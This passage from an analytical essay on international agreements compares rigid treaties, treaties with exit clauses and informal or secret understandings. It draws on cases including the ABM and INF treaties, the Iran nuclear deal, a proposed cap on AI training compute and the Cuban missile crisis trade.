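This threshold depends heavily on how fragile the informal agreement is. If the informal agreement held 90 percent of the time under good conditions, the rigid treaty would be the better choice only when p was below 1/16, or about 6 percent. Rivals that can sustain restraint through reciprocity need a treaty's extra credibility less, so they have more reason to avoid its rigidity.

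The same numbers illustrate Abbott and Snidal's point about ambiguity. Suppose the state believes only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.05 the treaty is worth 3.5 and the informal agreement 2.66; at 0.5 they are worth −1 and 1.4. A state that judges each option by its worst case will choose the informal agreement, even though the treaty may well turn out better.

### Treaties can also be flexible

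The calculation compares an informal agreement with a treaty that nobody can leave, but states can leave most treaties. Negotiators can give a treaty a fixed term, so that it lapses unless the parties renew it. They can add a procedure for amendments, or an escape clause that lets a state suspend an obligation temporarily without leaving. Most simply, they can let each party withdraw after giving notice. If treaties can offer this much flexibility, uncertainty alone does not explain why states would give up legal force.

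Exit clauses matter because the default rules for leaving a treaty are strict. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as its terms allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the text has no exit clause, a state generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

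Suppose that the state in the example can leave its treaty when conditions change but loses k by doing so, and that the treaty always stays in force when conditions are good. The treaty is then worth 4(1 − p) − pk. The table sets k at 2.

| Probability of change | Rigid treaty | Informal agreement | Treaty with an exit costing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.52 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.2 |
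| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.40 | 1.0 |

When the probability of change is p = 0.3, the informal agreement is better than the rigid treaty, but the treaty with an exit is better than both as long as a state loses less than 2.8 by leaving. At p = 0.5 that loss would have to be less than 1.2, so a state that thinks change quite likely will prefer a treaty only if it would lose very little by leaving.

A state's losses from leaving include any harm it suffers during the notice period. If that period is a quarter of the time over which the state would have lost 6, it loses 1.5 while it waits. At p = 0.3, that leaves 1.3 for the partner's anger and the damage to the state's reputation.

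Leaving can also be too easy. Suppose either state loses only 1 by leaving, so the treaty survives good conditions only 80 percent of the time. At p = 0.3, the treaty is then worth 1.94, slightly less than the informal agreement.

### How often treaties have exits

In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that 70 percent of a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series have withdrawal provisions and 19 percent have escape clauses. Most of the agreements also have a finite duration, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. Treaties as rigid as the one in the calculation are rare, since only 13 agreements, about 6 percent of the sample, have no escape clause, no withdrawal provision and no limit on their duration.

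Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats an agreement's fixed term as insurance against events that nobody can control. Her model predicts that states will use fixed terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms are costly to arrange. Her data supported these predictions. This result fits poorly with Guzman and Meyer's view that states are indifferent to the risk in any one commitment.

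In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) also concluded from case studies of security, trade and the environment that agreements are more flexible where states are less certain about future conditions. They had predicted this, and all five case studies that addressed the prediction supported it. The test was not very strict, because the contributors chose which predictions were relevant to their cases, although the editors asked them to look for contrary findings. The project also excluded tacit bargaining, so it cannot show when states prefer to have no written text at all.

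Koremenos (2019) argues that, under common conditions, an end date makes a treaty credible. Suppose a treaty turns out badly, and a state loses 2 units a year by complying but would lose 8 by breaking it. With three years left, complying would lose the state 6 in total, so it will probably comply until the treaty ends. With ten years left, it would lose 20, so it will break the treaty. Its partner can foresee this and will trust the shorter promise more.

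States can also design exit clauses to discourage abuse, for example by requiring a state to get the other parties' approval before it uses an escape clause or to give long notice before it withdraws. For this reason, Koremenos rejects Guzman's description of such clauses as softening an agreement and argues that carefully designed ones help keep states in it.

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows the effect of a long notice period. President Trump announced the United States' withdrawal in June 2017, but no party could give notice during the agreement's first three years, and notice took effect only after another year. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election that Trump lost. The next administration rejoined, and the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days. But the delay could not prevent a lasting change of policy, and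 the United States later began to withdraw again.

### Two lawful exits from arms treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice under the extraordinary-events clause common in arms control treaties. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He argued that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

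Bush's reason for withdrawing was the sort of change that the calculation describes. His government believed that a limit that had suited two superpowers now put the United States at a disadvantage because of other countries' missiles. Russia called the decision a mistake but still signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty with the United States before the ABM Treaty ended. The day after the withdrawal took effect, however, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement on nuclear reductions that had never entered into force. In 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. The withdrawal was lawful and seemed to do the United States little harm in 2002, but it may have done more in the long run.

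The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A party that wanted to leave had to give six months' notice and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. In February 2019 the United States gave notice, saying that Russia had deployed a cruise missile that the treaty prohibited. Russia denied this and suspended its own participation. The treaty ended on 2 August, and later that month the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

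In this case the United States used the exit clause mainly in response to an alleged violation, although American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The clause let the United States withdraw without breaking the treaty. It also gave Russia six months to destroy the disputed missile and save the agreement, but Russia did not. Under an informal agreement, the United States could have stopped complying at once.

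Both treaties had exit clauses and still lasted about thirty years. Such clauses can lead to legal disputes, however. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice expired, and announced it again in 2003. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal, even though the treaty lets each state decide for itself whether extraordinary events have jeopardised its interests.

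### Designing an exit from limits on AI

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) applies this experience to a hypothetical treaty in which the parties, including the NATO countries and China, would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Finke assumes the parties could not physically stop one another from exceeding the cap, so damage to reputation would be the main penalty for violating it.

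Such a cap would need a way to end, because the parties would be giving up large economic benefits and would want them back once AI was safe to develop. Finke reviewed nine treaties on arms, climate and ozone and found that none had a test for deciding when it had achieved its purpose and could end. Where they address endings, they deal mainly with states that want to leave early.

Finke compares several possible conditions for relaxing the cap. A good condition should accurately track whether the danger has fallen, let the parties verify that it has been met, preserve their sovereignty, and have worked in earlier agreements. The table gives Finke's ratings for three of the options.

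| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date is easy to verify but may arrive while the danger is still high. AI companies could also spend the months before it preparing to race ahead. Progress in safety is much closer to what the parties care about, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well. A council of experts could judge it, although governments might refuse to let the council decide.

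Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke takes this idea from the ozone convention, but the AI agreement would impose the restrictions at once and postpone only the terms for lifting them.

Each party could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose that period by imagining that a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when the outsider started building could resume training in time. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, and would fall at the 28th percentile in Koremenos and Allison Nau's study of 86 agreements.

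Finke's scenario does not address a problem with the short notice period. The cap applies to training, so a party may already own the chips it needs for a larger model. It could prepare quietly, give notice and start training four months later, leaving its rivals little time to respond. A longer notice period would protect them better but would make the treaty riskier to join if outsiders were catching up. Without such outsiders, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That precedent is weak, since any party could end the naval treaty for everyone from 1936 onwards by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so.

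### Which kinds of uncertainty favour informality

A flexible treaty works well when governments can name in advance the event that worries them and expect to see it coming. A third country's weapons programme often fits, because it takes years and other states can watch it grow. A state then loses little by giving six months' notice before it withdraws, compared with the harm it avoids by leaving. A fixed term suits more gradual uncertainty, such as whether a limit will still make sense in ten years.

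Uncertainty about domestic politics also favours a treaty, but one with an escape clause. In their contribution to the *Rational Design* project, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled leaders who cannot tell how strongly groups at home will press them to break an agreement. In their model, an escape clause makes the agreement work better because a government under pressure can suspend an obligation and return to it later.

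Informal agreements have a clearer advantage when conditions can change faster than any notice period the parties would accept for leaving a treaty. If a rival's breakthrough could matter within weeks, a state that must wait four months to respond may lose what the treaty's limit was supposed to protect. The state could ask for a treaty that allows immediate withdrawal, but that would give its partner little more assurance than an informal promise.

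The case for informality is also strong when governments do not know what they should limit. An exit clause lets them abandon a bad rule but does not help them find a better one. They could sign a vague treaty and add precise rules later, as they did for the ozone layer, but that approach suits cases where the problem develops slowly and the parties are willing to keep negotiating. Rivals that doubt that either condition holds may prefer a modest informal understanding that they can test and revise.

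An informal agreement lets a state stop cooperating as soon as it suspects the other side of cheating, but this flexibility does not help the state find out whether the suspicion is correct. A treaty can provide for inspections and exchanges of data, but only if both governments are willing to be inspected.

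## Speed and approval at home

Even after two governments agree on a text, a treaty may need the consent of a foreign ministry's lawyers, a cabinet and one or two chambers of a legislature. Each of them takes time and may refuse. A leader can avoid some of these approvals by choosing a less formal agreement, and Hathaway argues that leaders have more reason to do this when binding agreements are harder to make.

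### How approval affects the choice

Suppose a president values an agreement at 10 if it is a treaty and at 7 if it is nonbinding, because the partner will rely less on a nonbinding text. If the Senate rejects the treaty, the president gets nothing. The treaty is therefore the better choice only if the president thinks the Senate is more than 70 percent likely to approve it.

Delay raises that threshold. If the agreement matters for five years and approval takes up the first of them, the treaty is worth only 8, and q must exceed 7/8, or 87.5 percent. If a public defeat in the Senate would also harm the president by 2, the condition becomes

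8q − 2(1 − q) > 7,

which simplifies to q > 0.9.

An agreement is harder to get approved when several bodies must consent to it. If three bodies must approve and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, all three approve only about 73 percent of the time. The president would then choose a nonbinding text, even though each body would very probably have approved a binding one.

The other state's procedures can also favor a nonbinding agreement. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, quotes an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who said that many foreign regulators, including those of Canada, Australia and India, can sign only nonbinding arrangements with her agency. A binding agreement would have to go to a higher level of their governments, which can take years. Joint statements leave no time for ratification, because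 leaders usually issue them during a meeting or as it ends.

### The American routes

The US Constitution describes only one way to make an international agreement. The president may make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 attend. In practice presidents also use several easier routes.

| Route | Approval needed after negotiation | Permitted subjects | Binding? |
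|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Very broad | Yes |
| Executive agreement, approved afterwards by Congress | Majority in both houses | Broad, with some legal debate | Yes |
| Executive agreement, authorised in advance by Congress | None | Whatever the statute allows | Yes |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | The president's own powers, such as recognising governments | Yes |
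| Nonbinding agreement | None | Almost any | No |

Congress rarely approves an international agreement after it has been negotiated, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement. Much more often it authorises agreements in advance, through statutes that give the president little guidance. The president can then bind the country before Congress or the public knows that an agreement exists. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) reports that well over 90 percent of US international agreements since the late 1930s have been executive agreements.

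Presidents now send the Senate very few treaties. Bill Clinton submitted about 23 a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about five. Donald Trump submitted five in total during the first three and a half years of his first term. Executive agreements also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

Even for an executive agreement, an agency must get the State Department's permission before negotiating and again before concluding it, and the agreement then goes to Congress for information. None of these requirements applied to nonbinding agreements until 2023. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that his agency emailed its drafts to the State Department, which replied that the text was fine or asked the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

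A president who wants to limit weapons has fewer binding options than the table shows. Under a US arms control statute, only a treaty or new legislation can oblige the country to limit its forces in a militarily significant way. Richard Nixon used legislation in 1972, when both houses of Congress approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on offensive missiles. A president without enough votes for a treaty or legislation can still announce a nonbinding limit.

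### How approval works in China

In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the national legislature, the National People's Congress, decides whether to ratify the important ones. Under a 1990 law, these include political treaties, boundary and extradition treaties, and agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes. Many lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval.

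The Standing Committee normally meets every two months and decides by simple majority. The Communist Party controls both the committee and the State Council, so a treaty that the top leaders support is very unlikely to fail. The approval that matters probably comes earlier, from senior party figures, ministries and the military, and an informal agreement needs it too.

The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. President Clinton asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and in 1999 the Senate refused by 51 votes to 48. China's legislature has never voted it down. Chinese officials have described the treaty as under legislative review, while outside analysts generally attribute the delay to the leadership, which has little reason to ratify before the United States does.

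An informal agreement saves a Chinese leader some time, but it also spares an American president a real risk that ratification will fail. If the two countries avoid a treaty because ratification is difficult, the difficulty is mostly on the American side.

### Counting American nonbinding agreements

Until recently nobody, including the US government, had a full list of US nonbinding agreements. Bradley and colleagues built two databases. They found more than 800 joint statements and communiqués by searching White House and State Department publications. Formal nonbinding agreements, which often have numbered articles and signatures like a treaty, were harder to find because agencies leave many of them unpublished.

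The three lawyers examined 82 agencies and offices, and only eleven had substantial collections online. They then filed 23 requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand government records, and sued the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security for responding poorly. By May 2023 they had more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements from 34 agencies. The table lists the agencies with the most agreements.

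| Department or agency | Formal nonbinding agreements |
|---|---|
| Defense | 540 |
| Energy | 318 |
| State | 252 |
| Health and Human Services | 202 |
| Commerce | 128 |
| Export-Import Bank | 121 |
| Transportation | 120 |

The State Department, which is supposed to oversee American diplomacy, took part in only about a tenth of the nonbinding agreements. It advises agencies not to use "shall" in a nonbinding text, but 45 percent of these agreements contain the word.

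The same lawyers had already sued the State Department and obtained 5,689 of the memos it sends to Congress with each binding executive agreement. The memos cover 1989 to January 2017, about 200 agreements a year. Towards the end of that period, the nonbinding agreements in the databases begin to outnumber the binding ones.

Some of this growth may not be real, because agencies are less likely to have digitised their older agreements. But nearly all the officials Bradley and colleagues interviewed said their agencies were relying more on nonbinding agreements. The missing records also make the nonbinding total too low. The Defense Department alone identified about 6,000 relevant documents but had released only several hundred.

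The databases do not show that presidents use nonbinding agreements mainly to avoid a Senate vote. More than half of the formal nonbinding agreements provide for cooperation between regulators, and more than half provide for exchanges of information. An agency could have made many of these as executive agreements, which usually need no vote in Congress either. Lighter paperwork is a more likely reason for making those agreements nonbinding.

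Agencies still choose binding agreements when they need enforceable terms. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires one for any arrangement that involves transferring money or staff, partly so it can recover its expenses. The Defense Department sometimes signs one binding agreement to settle matters such as liability and property rights, then covers particular projects with nonbinding texts, which take much less time.

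The databases are least informative about the understandings rivals might reach on weapons. They exclude oral promises, so the Shenzhen understanding would not appear in them. They also exclude exchanges that produce no joint text. In 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping reached a cybersecurity agreement, which their governments announced in separate statements. Eight years later, Bradley and colleagues still described the underlying agreement as undisclosed.

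### The same trend in other countries

Bradley and colleagues also surveyed officials and scholars in thirteen other countries and the European Union. Most reported that nonbinding agreements had become more common, though the Dutch respondent had not seen an increase. Canada concludes hundreds of nonbinding agreements a year. In Mexico, about 70 percent of the agreements the foreign ministry reviews are nonbinding.

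Canada and Britain do not normally require their legislatures to approve treaties, yet officials there also make heavy use of nonbinding texts, which weakens any explanation that depends only on the US Senate. The respondents mentioned speed, flexibility, confidentiality and the growth of cooperation between regulators. A difficult legislature adds to these reasons for avoiding treaties.

British ministers must lay a treaty before Parliament for at least 21 days before ratifying it. They avoided this requirement in 2022 by making a nonbinding agreement to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, and a House of Lords committee opened an inquiry. After the UK Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in 2023, the government replaced the agreement with a treaty, hoping that binding assurances from Rwanda would answer the court's concerns.

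Few countries keep a complete public record of their nonbinding agreements. Spain passed a law in 2014 requiring a public registry, but the registry still did not exist when Bradley and colleagues finished their study. The study concentrated on constitutional democracies and did not cover China, so it cannot show whether Chinese ministries have followed the same trend.

### What the American reporting law covers

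Since 1972 the US executive branch has had to report executive agreements to Congress. Hathaway and colleagues concluded from memos and interviews with government lawyers that the executive branch had probably not reported all of them, and that Congress paid too little attention to those it received. In December 2022 Congress tightened these rules and extended them to some nonbinding agreements. The new law took effect on 19 September 2023.

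The law covers a nonbinding agreement if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either congressional foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. An agency must send such an agreement to the State Department within 15 days of concluding it. The State Department reports to Congress every month, explains the legal authority for each agreement and publishes the text within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must check compliance at least every three years.

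The State Department largely decides which agreements count as "significant", and its past practice suggests that it may interpret the word narrowly. Its annual digest of important legal developments mentioned only 112 formal nonbinding agreements between 1989 and 2019. Bradley and colleagues found more than 2,300 from the same years, so the digest covered about 5 percent. Members of Congress can ask for other agreements, but only if they know about them.

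The law also exempts nonbinding agreements that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, even if they are unclassified and important. A written understanding with a rival about military technology could go unreported if it relied on the Defense Department's authority. Officials could also avoid the law by making agreements over the telephone. Bradley and colleagues doubt that this will happen often, because agencies benefit from a written text that later officials can consult.

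The law only requires the executive branch to report an agreement after making it. Congress still has no vote, so nonbinding agreements are almost as quick to conclude as before.

### The Iran nuclear deal

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The text ran to more than 100 pages, and nobody signed it. The State Department called it a political commitment, though Iran insisted that it was binding.

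The Obama administration kept the 2015 Iran nuclear deal informal mainly because a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the administration had not used a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Republicans held 54 of the 100 Senate seats, and most of them opposed the deal.

Obama could carry out the American side of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without new legislation because Congress had already given presidents the power to waive sanctions. Congress briefly suspended that power in 2015 while it reviewed the text. Majorities in both houses opposed the deal, but in September 42 senators blocked a final vote on a resolution to reject it. Those 42 votes were enough to protect a nonbinding deal, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 votes for Senate approval.

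The deal nevertheless included some of the most intrusive verification any state has accepted in peacetime. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor Iran's production of centrifuges for 20 years and its supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, a procedure lasting at most 24 days would settle the dispute, and Iran could not block the outcome alone.

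A nonbinding agreement can therefore include strict inspections, but this one also drew on binding law. Iran already had a safeguards agreement with the agency under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it agreed to apply an additional protocol that gave inspectors wider access. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in a resolution that lifted international sanctions. The resolution also let a participant complain of a serious violation and bring the sanctions back without facing a veto.

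Leaving the Iran nuclear deal was much easier than negotiating it, because Trump did not need a vote in Congress or have to wait out a notice period. He announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. By November the United States had reimposed all the sanctions it had lifted under the deal.

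Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the Security Council procedure to restore UN sanctions, a step that Iran, Russia and China rejected as invalid.

A treaty would not necessarily have stopped Trump from leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Presidents left the ABM and INF treaties without asking the Senate, though they had to give notice first. Senate approval would have shown that many Republicans supported the deal, which might have made a Republican president less willing to abandon it. But that support did not exist in 2015, so Obama could choose only a nonbinding deal, a different deal or no deal.

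### Whether a harder route makes promises last

Lisa Martin's argument that ratification sends a signal also applies to an American president's choice between a treaty and an executive agreement. In her model, as Nyarko (2019) explains in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, only a president who means to keep the promise will think a treaty worth the effort of winning two-thirds of the Senate. A less committed president will use an executive agreement, so foreign governments can judge how serious the president is by which one he chooses.

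Martin tested this on 4,953 agreements from 1980 to 1999. She found that the value of the relationship with the partner predicted whether a president used a treaty, while the number of seats each party held did not. She measured value by the partner's economic size and wealth and by whether the agreement was multilateral. An earlier study by Lawrence Margolis, covering 1943 to 1977, instead concluded that presidents turned to executive agreements when they lacked support in the Senate.

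Foreign leaders sometimes behave as Martin would expect. Bush first offered Vladimir Putin a nonbinding agreement on the nuclear cuts later set out in the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. Putin insisted on a binding text, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed. But the Senate also wanted a treaty, so the choice of a treaty was not only a sign of how serious Bush was.

Hathaway, by contrast, argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that treaties are less reliable than executive agreements approved by Congress. Many treaties need a further act of Congress before American courts can apply them, and Congress may never pass it. When Congress approves an executive agreement, it can make the necessary changes to domestic law in the same vote. She also argued that a president acting alone can withdraw more easily from a treaty than from an agreement that both houses have approved.

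Nyarko tried to settle the matter by comparing how long treaties and executive agreements lasted. His working paper covers 7,966 of them from 1982 to 2012, all on the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. He used duration because compliance is hard to define and compare. For example, it is not obvious how to weigh a breach of a tax treaty against a breach of a limit on nuclear weapons.

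Many of the agreements were still in force when the data ended. If one began in 2005 and was still in force in 2012, a researcher knows only that it lasted at least seven years. Leaving such agreements out would make agreements look less durable than they are. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, which counts the seven years without assuming that the agreement then ended.

He found that treaties last significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for other factors that might affect their duration. A small yearly difference can have a large effect over time. In a hypothetical case where 2 percent of treaties and 4 percent of executive agreements ended each year, 67 percent of the treaties but only 44 percent of the executive agreements would remain after 20 years.

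Nyarko's result is evidence against Hathaway's view of reliability, but it does not prove that Senate approval makes an agreement last. Presidents may use treaties for more permanent matters. An extradition treaty will probably outlast an executive agreement on a three-year research project, whatever form either takes. Researchers can control for such differences only as far as the data record them. An agreement can also remain on the official list for years after both governments have lost interest in it.

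We can conclude even less from the study about nonbinding agreements, because every agreement in its sample is binding under international law. Nyarko also explicitly excludes newer kinds of agreement, such as the Iran deal. If treaties last longer because they are politically difficult to approve, nonbinding agreements should be the least durable. But if treaties last longer because presidents use them for more stable matters, we cannot infer from the result how long a nonbinding agreement would last.

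### What a leader gives up by avoiding the legislature

Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so a president who wants a treaty normally needs votes from political opponents. Those opponents may later win the presidency and decide whether to keep the agreement. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and each lasted about 30 years. The United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three. Three cases prove little, and the United States eventually left both treaties despite the large majorities. But a promise that depends on one president's support is at risk when that president leaves office.

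The case for going around the legislature is strongest when an agreement brings benefits quickly and either side can respond if the other stops cooperating. The US and Chinese governments, for example, used a nonbinding memorandum in 2009 to set up joint research on energy-efficient buildings. If one side had stopped paying for research or sharing the results, the other could have done the same. A nonbinding agreement can also be a first step. An official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, which tends to use such agreements with countries like China and Russia, described them as "trust-building exercises".

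The case for an informal agreement is weaker when one side must give up something valuable first. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia before it received most of its sanctions relief, but it could rebuild its stockpile, and later did. A state that had to destroy something it could not replace would have more reason to ask whether the next American president would keep the agreement.

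Leaders can sometimes win domestic support without a treaty. The Kimberley Process, an international scheme to stop trade in diamonds that finance wars, is nonbinding, but Congress wrote it into American law through the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which needed only ordinary majorities. A later president who denounced the scheme could not repeal the statute without Congress.

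## Secrecy, deniability and ambiguity

A president who bypasses the Senate usually still announces the agreement, but governments sometimes want to conceal what they have agreed. A treaty makes that difficult because legislators expect to read it before they vote on it, and the United Nations publishes the treaties its members register.

An oral understanding leaves less evidence than a treaty, and either government can deny it. Treaties can also be secret, as when Germany and the Soviet Union divided Eastern Europe in a secret protocol to their 1939 pact. But a secret treaty leaves signed copies that someone may later publish. It also loses part of its legal value, because under the UN Charter a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice.

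### What governments conceal, and from whom

| What the parties conceal | Example | Whom they keep it from | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| That an agreement exists | The American promise in 1962 to remove missiles from Turkey | The public, allies, Congress and most US officials | A concession that does not look like one |
| What it says | Limits on spying between the United States and Israel | Other states and the public | Protection for intelligence work, and no pressure to offer others the same terms |
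| How little they agree | The Basic Principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1972 | The public and critics at home | A visible success before they have settled the dispute |

Secret terms can be unclear even to the parties. Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* notes that the United States and Israel have signed informal accords on intelligence since 1951, the first of them in secret. The two countries also spy on each other to some extent. Because such accords are incomplete, the two governments sometimes struggle to tell cheating from the spying they tolerate.

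Officials also hide agreements from rivals in their own government. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on US talks with the Soviet Union in 1970, Secretary of State William Rogers complained that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was meeting the Soviet ambassador about Cuba without telling him. Rogers had spoken to the ambassador and "looked foolish because he didn't know".

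### How the Cuban missile crisis ended

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested in a letter that Soviet forces would have no reason to stay if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he broadcast a tougher proposal, which also required the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey and called for inspectors to visit both Cuba and Turkey.

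President Kennedy answered that evening in two parts. The public part was a letter he released to the press, *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962). It took up Khrushchev's first proposal and left out Turkey. If the Soviet Union removed its weapons under UN supervision, the United States would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion.

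Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, delivered the private part orally to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty but could say nothing about it in public, because NATO had formally approved the Turkish bases and a unilateral announcement would tear the alliance apart. He thought the withdrawal would take four or five months. Dobrynin reported the conversation to Moscow the same night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962).

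Secretary of State Dean Rusk had proposed the oral message at a small meeting in the president's office. According to a later account by McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, the participants agreed to tell nobody else about the assurance and to warn the Soviet government that any mention of it would make it void. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reprints Bundy's description with other accounts of the crisis.

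On 28 October Khrushchev publicly agreed to dismantle the missiles and did not mention Turkey. He also sent a confidential *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). In it he accepted the need for secrecy but wrote that his public offer had taken into account Kennedy's agreement to resolve the matter of the Turkish bases. If Kennedy had kept the letter or answered it, the trade would have had a written record.

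Robert Kennedy gave the letter back two days later. Dobrynin reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962) that Kennedy confirmed the understanding but would not put it in even the most confidential letter. Kennedy said that such letters could surface years later and that this one could do his political career irreparable harm. He offered his word as a guarantee and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter without waiting for instructions because he thought a refusal would only weaken Kennedy's assurance.

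President Kennedy needed secrecy because he was giving up an ally's missiles under threat. Turkey might conclude that the United States would trade away its security, and other NATO members might wonder whether it would do the same to them. Congressional elections were also a week away when his brother returned the letter.

Khrushchev had less reason to want secrecy, but he was under great pressure to settle. An American reconnaissance plane had been shot down over Cuba on 27 October, and Robert Kennedy had asked for an answer within a day. The private assurance also let Khrushchev tell the Soviet leadership that the missiles in Turkey were coming out. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, recalled in 1989 that the president expected this to help Khrushchev. Khrushchev also wanted further agreements with Kennedy, and wrote that the two governments could not put off the issues that might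 cause another crisis.

### Keeping the promise without admitting it

The United States could not remove the missiles unnoticed, so it needed another explanation. American officials told Turkey and Italy, which also had Jupiters, that NATO was replacing obsolete missiles with submarines in the Mediterranean. The explanation was plausible because the Jupiters really were obsolete and vulnerable.

In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historians William Burr and Leopoldo Nuti count nine American officials who knew about the promise, not including Vice President Lyndon Johnson. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Rusk told Congress that there had been no deal. When Italy's prime minister raised the possibility with Kennedy and McNamara in January 1963, both denied it. Kissinger, then a professor at Harvard, visited Rome that month and found that almost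 everyone he spoke to believed there had been a deal. Some had noticed that Washington wanted the removals to begin by 1 April.

Turkey's generals were reluctant to give up the missiles. The United States increased military aid that it had planned to cut, and it sent a missile submarine to the port of Izmir to reassure them. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the State Department told its embassies not to help journalists photograph the dismantling, but it also advised the host governments against blocking photographs of the trucks because too much secrecy might draw attention. The handwritten *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1963) reported that the last Jupiter in Turkey had come down on 24 April, almost six months after the promise.

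The Americans did not fully admit the trade until 1989. Robert Kennedy's diary described it explicitly, but Sorensen removed the passage when he edited the diary for publication after Kennedy's death. In Turkey, though, the former prime minister İsmet İnönü told parliament in 1970 that the country had learned in 1963 of a deal between the Americans and the Soviets.

### What enforced a secret promise

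Secrecy removes one of the main penalties for breaking a promise. Other states cannot lose faith in a government for violating an agreement they have never heard of. If Kennedy had broken his secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey after the Cuban missile crisis, some of his allies would have been pleased. Khrushchev also had to carry out his side of the deal first. By 11 December 1962 he could write that he had withdrawn his missiles and bombers from Cuba, while the Jupiters stayed in Turkey until April 1963.

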